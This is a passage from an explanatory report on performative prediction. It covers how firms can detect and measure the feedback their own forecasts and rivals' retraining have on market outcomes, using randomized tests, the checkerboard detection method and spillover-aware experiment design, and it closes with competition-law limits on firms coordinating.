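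The firm would still not learn how much of the triggering came from its own orders. It can extend the model to test whether other traders' orders tend to follow its own. But as Lee notes, excitation in this model means that some events help predict others, not that they cause them. A fast firm's orders may come before its rivals' because it reads the same news sooner.

### Why logged predictions are hard to interpret

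A firm usually cannot tell whether its predictions affect outcomes by checking whether outcomes were higher when its predictions were higher, even if its records link every prediction to its outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows why. A model normally gives the same prediction whenever it receives the same inputs, or features, so the firm never sees what would have happened to a case with those features under a different prediction.

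Suppose a travel company predicts a hotel's bookings from x, the number of people searching for flights to the city. It predicts 4x, and bookings average 4x. If average bookings equal ax plus b times the prediction, the records show only that a + 4b = 4. The prediction may have no effect (a = 4, b = 0), or it may account for half the bookings (a = 2, b = 0.5) or all of them (a = 0, b = 1). If the company switched to a model that predicted 3x, bookings would average 4x, 3.5x or 3x respectively. Its records fit all three cases equally well, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

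Testing the new model on old records would also be misleading. If the loss is squared error and the old model fit its own data as well as possible, switching to a different model raises the old fit's mean squared error above its level on the training data by b² times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. With b = 0.5 and predictions that differ by 10, the increase is 25.

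Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which logged predictions can reveal their own effect.

- **The predictions contain randomness.** Some systems add noise to protect privacy, so cases with the same features receive different predictions. The firm can then estimate the effect of any prediction that the old model might have made for such a case. A firm can also add randomness deliberately.
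- **The model is more complex than the direct effect of the features.** Suppose the travel company predicts 4x + x², and bookings average 4x + 0.5x². If searches affect bookings directly only in a straight line, the curved part must come from the prediction, so b is 0.5 and a is 2. The conclusion is wrong if the direct effect of searches is itself curved.
- **The output falls into categories.** If a website labels a hotel "popular" when its score passes a cutoff, hotels just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, so a jump in bookings at the cutoff shows the effect of the label. Applying this estimate to hotels far from the cutoff requires assuming that the label's effect simply adds to that of the features.

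They tested these conditions on census income data with simulated feedback. When the old predictions were a fixed function of the features and none of the conditions held, using those predictions as an input made forecasts under a new model worse. Under each of the three conditions, using them made the forecasts robust to the change of model.

These methods work only if the firm stored its predictions when it made them. They also assume that predictions do not change the features and that each outcome depends only on the prediction for that case. Both assumptions are doubtful in a shared market. The first is doubtful because last month's price is often a feature, and the firm's earlier forecasts may have affected it. The second is doubtful because a label that sends guests to one hotel also takes them from another. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave such spillovers to future work.

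### Data that move for two reasons

Retraining gives the firm a further source of variation, since the old and new models make different predictions from the same features. But the world has usually changed between the two models as well. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, include both kinds of change in one formula. In round t, the data come from

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ.

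D(θ) is the part of the data that responds to the firm's model, Pₜ is the part that changes only for outside reasons, and αₜ is Pₜ's share of the total. For a lender, Pₜ might describe applicants who don't try to improve their score.

Each round of retraining now multiplies the distance to the current stable point by at most (1 − αₜ)εβ/μ. If half the data come from outside (αₜ = 0.5), a price-forecasting market with c = 1.2 has a factor of 0.6, so retraining converges instead of diverging. A firm in this market would measure an update ratio of 0.6. If the customers who ignored forecasts then left, the ratio would double to 1.2 even though no firm had changed its forecasting method.

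Outside change also moves the stable point, so retraining has to chase it. Lee and Zrnic compare the firm's loss in each round with the loss at that round's stable point and add up the differences. Their main result is that the total is at most

L/(1 − γ) × (initial distance from the stable point + total distance the stable point moves).

Here γ is the largest contraction factor in any round and must be below one. L limits how fast the loss can change with the model. The total remains bounded however long the firm keeps retraining if the outside part stays the same, but it can keep growing if the outside part keeps changing. In a simulation based on the credit records of 30,000 people, a large outside share reduced the total when the outside group stayed fixed and increased it when the group changed at random every round.

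Forecast errors are also a poor guide to how far a market is from settling, because of the factor 1/(1 − γ). Suppose outside changes raise the stable forecast by 1 each month and feedback is self-fulfilling. A retraining firm's forecast ends up 2 below the stable forecast if γ is 0.5, and 10 below if γ is 0.9. In both cases the price averages only 1 above the firm's forecast, because the low forecast holds the price down.

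The formula describes a mixture whose parts are already known, so a firm can't use it to divide an observed change between D and Pₜ. Rivals that retrain their models fit neither part well. The firm doesn't control those models, but it has influenced the data they learn from, so the rivals' next models are partly a delayed response to its own.

### What rivals' records would add

If ten firms in the market where each forecast adds 0.12 times its value to the price all retrain on the same day by the same method, they make the same forecast, θ, and the price averages 10 + 1.2θ. A firm that compares the price with its own past forecasts will estimate its effect as 1.2, ten times the true figure. It might conclude that it could stop the runaway by freezing its forecast, but one of the ten firms can't stop it alone.

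If the firms retrained on different days and one firm knew the dates, it could compare prices just before and just after each rival's update, as researchers did with changes to Zillow's algorithm. Without the dates, a rival's update would look like any other outside shock. To estimate the effect per unit of change in a rival's forecast, the firm would also need to know how far that forecast moved.

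Firms may not have complete records of their own systems. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on trading agents built on language models. No study it covers recorded all five things needed to reconstruct a trading decision: the inputs with their times, the agent's reasoning, the link between the order and its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. The closest recorded three. Companies that host models can also update them without notice, so a firm may not know when its agent changed.

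The survey cites tests in which leading models made the same decision on identical inputs only 50–96% of the time. This inconsistency makes auditing harder, but it could supply some of the randomness that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues require, if the firm logged the exact inputs.

The gap is wider across firms. Ren and colleagues conclude that no single firm's records can show whether agents herd, collude or fail together. Some studies record messages between agents, but almost always within one firm's system or a simulated market, and none records coordination across firms in a live market. Financial supervisors can see more than any one firm because they can use order records to reconstruct who ordered what and when. Those records don't include the model version behind an order or the reason for it. None of the supervisory texts in the survey prescribes a format for recording an agent's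 decisions.

Statistical measures of herding and of correlation between traders' positions already exist, but no study in the survey had applied them to live trading by agents. Ren and colleagues suggest starting with public contests in which agents trade real money and a blockchain records every trade. Researchers could use these records to check whether the agents' positions move together. They would also need the dates of the agents' updates to find out whether one agent's update changed what the others did next.

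## What a firm can learn by varying its own predictions

A firm can learn the effect of its predictions from its logs if the predictions contain some randomness, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed. Most deployed models contain none, but a firm can add it. If the firm randomly chooses which customers or markets receive a changed prediction, fuel prices, seasons and rivals' plans affect both groups equally on average. Any difference in outcomes that is too large to be chance must then come from the predictions. The drawback is that the firm has to make some predictions worse on purpose.

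### The checkerboard test

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces CheckerBoard detection, a three-stage test of whether predictions change the mix of cases a firm sees later. For example, a lender may attract more applicants of whatever kind it approves.

1. The firm replaces its model with an arbitrary rule. It divides the range of one feature, such as income, into bands, and predicts "will repay" in some bands and "will default" in the others. After a fixed number of cases, called a trial, it swaps the two predictions, and it swaps them again after every further trial.
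2. For each trial, the firm compares the first 100 cases with the last 100. It calculates how much the share of correct predictions changed during the trial, and how much the share of incorrect ones changed, separately for each predicted class.
3. A statistical test compares the two sets of changes across all trials. If correct predictions attract more cases of the same kind, the correct share tends to rise during a trial and the incorrect share tends to fall.

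Swapping the predictions helps cancel outside trends. If repayment is rising in one income band for other reasons, the rule will look increasingly accurate there while it predicts repayment, and increasingly inaccurate after the swap.

Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no real data with confirmed feedback of this kind, so they simulated streams of 100,000 cases drawn from clusters. The clusters' weights started between 0 and 1, and each time a case received the prediction that drives the feedback, its cluster's weight changed by σ. The table gives the share of 50 runs in which the test indicated feedback.

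| Strength of feedback, σ | Self-defeating feedback | Self-fulfilling feedback in one class only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The test reliably detects strong feedback, but when feedback is at its weakest level, the test reports it no more often than when there is none. False alarms are also more common than they should be. The researchers set the significance level at 1% and tested two classes, so about 2% of runs without feedback should have produced a false alarm. The actual rate ranged from 0% to 20% across their experiments, which they consider low.

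Part of the excess may come from the statistical test, which assumes that the two sets of changes are independent. If every prediction in a window is either correct or incorrect, a rise in one share is an equal fall in the other. Treating these changes as independent would by itself raise a nominal 1% false-alarm rate to about 7% for each class. A firm can find its own false-alarm rate by applying many checkerboard patterns to old records, where nobody acted on those patterns, and counting the alarms.

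The test also failed when one class was rare. Gower-Winter and colleagues added simulated feedback to three real datasets. The test detected this feedback almost perfectly in the water quality and loan application data at all but its weakest level, but never detected it in the credit card fraud data, where only 0.172% of cases were positive. At that rate, about 84% of 100-case windows would contain no positives.

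### Drift alarms and settled loops

Many firms already run automatic alarms for drift. ADWIN raises an alarm when the averages of recent and older data differ, and DDM raises one when a model's error rate climbs. Gower-Winter and colleagues paired each alarm with two simple models, one that guessed at random and one that predicted class 1 whenever the feature was above zero.

With random guesses, neither alarm reliably detected feedback, because the guesses didn't push the data in any particular direction. With the fixed cutoff, ADWIN detected feedback at every strength except the weakest and did better than the checkerboard test. DDM never detected it, because the feedback moved cases toward the model's predictions and so the error rate didn't rise.

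ADWIN reacts the same way to outside drift as to feedback. The checkerboard test raised few alarms when the simulated data drifted only for outside reasons, but it missed feedback when sudden outside changes came more than once per trial. Slow drift could also cause errors by moving a cluster of cases from one band into another before a trial ended.

For a firm with an established model, the most important result is that the test can miss feedback once the loop has settled. When the checkerboard rule handled every case, the test detected feedback in all runs. Detection fell to 58% of runs when a quarter of the cases went to the cutoff model instead, and to 4% when half did. The cutoff model soon filled each side of its cutoff with the class it predicted there. After that the mix of cases stayed the same, so there was no drift left to detect. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that a firm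 must detect performative drift before its model reaches a stable state. They suggest giving all cases to the checkerboard rule at first and moving them gradually to the model.

The price-forecasting example has the same problem. With c = 0.5, the forecast and the average price both settle at 20. No drift alarm would go off, even though the forecast accounts for half of that price. The firm could detect this effect by raising its forecast to 22, which would raise the average price to 21. A firm with an established model should therefore measure how outcomes respond when it changes a prediction, rather than wait for the data to drift.

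### How many random predictions a test needs

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test of this kind that a firm can run before it has trained any model. The firm assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, acts on it, and compares how often the outcome occurs in the two groups. If the outcome has probability p₀ after a prediction of 0 and p₁ after a prediction of 1, the number of cases needed in each group at the 5% level is

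N = 3.84 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²].

If a prediction raises the chance of the outcome from 50% to 60%, N is 190. If it raises the chance only to 51%, N is about 19,200. With these values of N, the expected test result is exactly at the threshold for significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. To find it 80% of the time, the firm needs about twice as many cases.

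Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *regions of indistinguishability* for effects too small to detect with the number of cases a firm can test. In their simulations, 10 cases per group were enough to detect very large effects, but 10,000 were too few when p₀ and p₁ were nearly equal. A negative result therefore means only that any effect is probably smaller than the test could detect.

The simple comparison also assumes that the prediction affects everyone in the same way. If a poor credit rating makes some borrowers default and others more careful, the two effects can cancel, and the comparison will show no effect. In medicine, giving patients random predictions may be unethical however small the sample.

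### Performative power

A firm also needs to know whether its effect is large enough to matter. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) measures this by how far the firm could move people's data. For each action the firm could take, the paper averages the distance between people's current data and the data they would have under that action. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages. If each unit added to a forecast moves the price by 0.1, and the firm could change its forecast by up to 5 units, its performative power over the price is 0.5.

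P also limits how much the firm can lose by ignoring feedback. A firm that fits past data has a loss at most 4LP above the lowest it could achieve by steering, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. If P is small, ordinary retraining does nearly as well as any more elaborate method.

Competition can reduce a firm's performative power to zero. Suppose two lenders each approve applicants whose score is above a cutoff, and applicants can raise their scores with some effort. A single lender can set a high cutoff, and applicants will work to reach it as long as the loan is worth more to them than the effort. With two lenders, applicants go to whichever has the lower cutoff, so each lender undercuts the other until any lower cutoff would lose money. At that point, a lender that raises its cutoff sends applicants to its rival without changing their scores, and it can't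 profitably lower the cutoff either. Hardt and colleagues prove that neither lender has any performative power at this equilibrium if only actions that don't lose money are considered.

Feedback in a market can be strong even when each firm has little power. Hardt and colleagues consider a market in which each customer picks one of C firms at random, so each firm has 1/C of a monopolist's power. As C grows, each firm has less reason to account for its own effect, but the firms' combined effect stays as large as before, and their equilibrium approaches a stable point of the monopolist's market. If the firms colluded, their power would add up, and they could steer customers as a monopolist would.

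### An experiment on search results

*An Engine Not a Camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) showed that outsiders can measure a firm's performative power without its cooperation. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own price-comparison service in search results. The case depended partly on how many clicks a website loses when Google moves it down the page.

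The researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged search pages before the user saw them. For each search, it chose at random between leaving the page alone and making one of several changes, such as swapping the first two results or hiding the ads. The rearranging took about 40 milliseconds. The extension saved each choice so that a user who repeated a search would see the same arrangement. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 participants, almost all on Google.

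When the extension moved the first result down one place, the result's share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. Combining a lower place with ads and shopping boxes had a larger effect than either change alone. In searches where Google normally displayed a shopping box, the first result got 66% fewer clicks when it was moved down one place on a page with ads and boxes than when it stayed first on a page without them.

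Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt use this figure to estimate Google's power over a price-comparison site. Suppose 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is one of the top two results. Suppose also that changing the results page removes about 53% of these clicks, an estimate that allows for a smaller effect when the site is in second place. Google can then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

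In every arrangement, whichever result came first received the most clicks on average. The researchers infer that all of these rankings were close to performatively stable. A search engine that learned from clicks could therefore keep its ranking even if another order were better. Google's original ranking did contain information, because its top result drew more clicks in first place than the other results did when moved there.

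The randomization makes the effect on these users convincing, but the researchers had recruited the participants personally. They also assumed that rearranging a page did not affect later searches, which is plausible for small changes that users don't notice. The Commission's investigation describes an earlier experiment on Bing that ended after a week because the results had become noticeably worse. Neither experiment could show how websites would respond to a permanent change, for example by rewriting their pages.

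### Adding noise to a live model

A firm that can't replace its model with coin tosses can add a little noise to each prediction. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) developed this method in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* for large systems in which many models feed into one another and nobody can list every way a prediction might affect later ones. At time t, the firm publishes its prediction plus a small random number. It then checks whether its predictions at time t + 1 depend on that number. Because the number is random, any such dependence must come from feedback.

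The method gives a slope, β, which is how much a unit added to today's prediction changes tomorrow's. With n predictions, the variance of the estimated slope is approximately

natural variance of tomorrow's predictions / (n × variance of the added noise).

If the predictions have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, 10,000 predictions give a standard error of 0.1, and a million give 0.01. The firm can reduce this error by first predicting tomorrow's value from today's and using only the part it failed to predict. If that removes three-quarters of the natural variance, the firm needs a quarter as many predictions for the same standard error.

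Narang and colleagues add noise to several firms' models at once. They assume that each firm's data are a fixed linear function of all the firms' models, plus a part that doesn't depend on them. In each round, every firm collects one sample of data under the current models and another after all the firms have added noise to theirs. Each firm uses its current estimates of the models' effects on its data to predict the difference between the two samples, then corrects the estimates in proportion to its error.

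Suppose a firm first assumes that its forecast has no effect on the price. It raises the forecast by 2, and the price comes out 0.5 higher. The firm expected no change, so its error is 0.5. It multiplies this error by the change of 2 and by a small step size, say 0.05, and revises its estimated effect from 0 to 0.05. If it repeats this over many rounds with shrinking steps, the squared error of its estimates falls in proportion to one over the number of rounds. Meanwhile, the firm can use the estimates to improve its model.

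Narang and colleagues assume that firms can see one another's models, because customers must see the models to respond to them. That is reasonable for posted prices but not for private forecasts. A firm that wants to know only its own effect doesn't need to see its rivals' models if their random changes are independent of its own, because those changes then average out. However, it will learn only the immediate effect, because both samples come from the same round, before anyone has retrained. They don't include the effect of rivals later fitting their models to the changed data.

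### Measuring the rivals' response

To include that response, a firm can change its forecast and hold the change while its rivals keep retraining. Suppose nine firms forecast the same price,

y = 10 + 0.1(θ₁ + … + θ₉) + noise,

and each normally sets its next forecast to the last average price. The market has settled when one firm adds δ to its forecast and leaves it there. The price immediately rises by 0.1δ. The eight rivals see this and each raise their forecasts by 0.1δ, which adds 0.08δ to the price. They respond to that rise too, and each further addition is 0.8 times the one before.

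| Times rivals have retrained | Total change in the average price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10δ |
| 1 | 0.18δ |
| 2 | 0.24δ |
| 5 | 0.37δ |
| 10 | 0.46δ |
| In the end | 0.50δ |

The first change divided by the final one is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Subtracting this ratio from one gives 0.8, the combined influence of the eight rivals. This excludes the firm's own influence of 0.1, because the firm held its forecast fixed. Adding it gives 0.9, the feedback of the market when everyone retrains. The firm can calculate this without knowing how many rivals it has or what models they use.

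The calculation also works for self-defeating feedback. If each firm's influence is −0.1, the price first falls by 0.1δ but ends about 0.056δ below its starting level, because the rivals' responses offset nearly half of the change. The ratio of the first change to the final one is about 1.8. One minus this ratio is −0.8, and adding the firm's own −0.1 gives a total of −0.9.

The test can even reveal a market that would run away if every firm kept retraining. With nine firms that each have an influence of 0.12, the total is 1.08, but the market settles while one firm holds its forecast fixed, because the other eight influences add up to only 0.96. The first effect is 0.12δ and the final one is 3δ, so the firm can calculate the total of 1.08 without having to observe a runaway. However, the effect takes 73 retrainings to come within 5% of its final value, compared with 13 in the original example.

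All of this assumes that the price responds linearly and that all the firms forecast the same price and retrain on it. If they forecast different things, the spectral radius is not simply the sum of their influences. The assumptions allow rivals to move only part of the way to their new fit, since this changes the speed of the response but not its final size. However, rivals must not notice the experiment and react to it directly, and no firm can enter, leave or switch methods while it runs. The firm also needs a way to remove price changes that have outside causes, such as a comparison with similar markets where it didn't vary its predictions.

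### What the test costs

Noise in the price makes these small effects expensive to measure. Suppose the price has a noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the firm adds either 0.5 or −0.5 to each forecast at random. With an influence of 0.1, the average price differs by only 0.1 between the two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the 5% level, with noise of standard deviation s, the total number of independent observations must be about

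4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d².

This comes to about 3,100 observations. A firm that sells in 200 separate local markets and observes each price once a week would need 16 weeks. A firm that forecasts a single price would need more than 12 years of daily data, at about 250 trading days a year, and the market would be unlikely to stay the same for that long.

Varying the forecasts also makes them less accurate. A forecast that is 0.5 too high raises the price by 0.05, so it misses by an extra 0.45. This adds about 0.2 to a squared error of 1. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes the same tradeoff, in which more noise makes feedback easier to measure but makes users' predictions worse.

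In this example, though, the total loss of accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the shift. With shifts of ±1, the firm needs only a quarter as many observations but loses four times as much accuracy on each. A larger shift therefore gives an answer sooner for the same total loss. However, rivals and customers are more likely to notice it, and the response may no longer be linear.

The 3,100 observations are enough only to detect the immediate effect, with a standard error of about 0.036. If the firm could measure the final effect equally well, its estimate of the market's total feedback would have a standard error of about 0.04. The 95% interval would run from about 0.82 to 0.98, so the firm could conclude that the market settles but not how slowly. Stopping the test after the rivals' first response would save time, but the firm would have to estimate the increase of 0.08 with a standard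 error of 0.05, which is too imprecise to detect it reliably.

### When test groups affect one another

Comparisons between groups are misleading when a change to one group affects the other. Suppose a travel site labels one of two similar hotels "popular", and ten guests who would have booked the other hotel choose the labeled one. Bookings go from 100 each to 110 and 90. The comparison gives an effect of 20, but labeling both hotels might have brought in no extra guests.

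Rivals can cause the opposite mistake. In the nine-firm market, suppose the firm raises its forecast by δ in half of its local markets, and each rival fits one model to data from all of them. The rivals see an average increase and raise their forecasts everywhere. In the end, the price is 0.3δ higher in the changed markets and 0.2δ higher in the others. The difference is still 0.1δ, as it was on the first day, so the firm would calculate a ratio of one and conclude that its rivals don't respond, although their combined influence is 0.8. If the firm made equal numbers of upward and downward shifts, the average in the rivals' data wouldn't change.

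A firm can fix this by making each group large enough to contain the spillover. The travel site can apply its labels to every hotel in some cities and compare those cities with the rest, since few guests who want a room in one city will book in another. The site then has one independent observation per city instead of one per hotel. The comparison also works when rivals fit a separate model for each city.

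If rivals pool their data across all markets, no market is unaffected by the firm's changes, so the firm has to vary its forecast over time instead. It raises the forecast everywhere for some weeks and lowers it everywhere for others, in random order. A regular order could coincide with a season or with the rivals' retraining dates, and it can also distort the measured effect. If the firm in the example alternated between +δ and −δ every time its rivals retrained, their response to the previous shift would partly cancel the effect of the current one. The price would move by only about 0.056δ each way, about half the firm's true immediate effect.

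Each period must also be long enough for rivals' response to develop, which takes about 13 retrainings in the example. If rivals retrain weekly and the firm uses only the last 7 weeks of each 20-week period, ten periods take almost four years. Few firms could run such a test, and those that can will often learn only the immediate effect and a rough lower limit on the rivals' response.

Rivals' experiments mislead a firm only if they are synchronized with its own. Hansen, Misra and Pai found in simulations that sellers can badly misjudge demand when their algorithms test the same prices at the same time. A firm can prevent this by using a random number generator to set the dates and sizes of its shifts.

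### Acting on a positive result

Given the rate of false alarms, a firm that finds feedback should first repeat the test on new data. The right response then depends on both the sign and strength of the feedback.

| Total feedback when everyone retrains | Smaller steps | Retraining in turn | Penalty for leaving a reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near or below −1 | Reduces the swings and can stop them | Reduces the swings and can stop them | Also works, but costs accuracy |
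| Below 1 but close to it | Makes the market settle more slowly | Helps somewhat | Speeds up settling, at some cost in accuracy |
| Above 1 | Only slows the runaway | Doesn't stop the runaway | Can stop the runaway if it is large enough |

A firm can easily assume, wrongly, that every loop overshoots, and so respond to slow drift by taking smaller steps. In a self-fulfilling loop near the threshold, smaller steps prolong the drift.

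In the nine-firm market with a total of 0.9, one firm could lower the total only to 0.8, even if it stopped retraining altogether. The market would still benefit, because the time constant of its recovery from a shock would fall from 9.5 rounds to 4.5. But only that firm would lose accuracy, as with a penalty that one firm adopts alone.

A firm can also retrain less often. Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025), in *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, point out that each new model changes the direction of the drift in the data. They simulated borrowers who respond to a credit model, and trained a neural network on two rounds of data to translate drifted records back into their original form. Without the translation, the original model's accuracy fell from about 72% to 63% over ten rounds. With it, accuracy in the last round was 67.5%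 if the drift kept one direction and 65.8% if retraining kept changing the direction. Accuracy also varied much more between runs when the direction kept changing.

A model retrained every round on fresh outcomes stayed at 71–72% in both cases, so firms have little reason to retrain less often when outcomes arrive quickly. The argument for waiting is stronger when outcomes arrive late, as for a lender who learns only years later whether a loan was repaid.

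Several of these responses would work better if firms coordinated. They could agree on retraining dates, share the cost of a penalty, or pool their experiments to estimate the whole reflexivity matrix much faster. But competitors who exchange plans or data about future prices risk breaking competition law in the United States and the European Union, even if they do so to keep the market stable. The information that would let nine firms stagger their updates could also help them raise prices together, and as Hardt and colleagues showed, firms that collude regain the steering power they lose by competing. The lawsuits against RealPage concerned landlords who shared a supplier, so handing the data to a common software company does not remove the risk. A firm can avoid it by choosing its step size, penalty and retraining dates alone, using only its own experiments and public prices.
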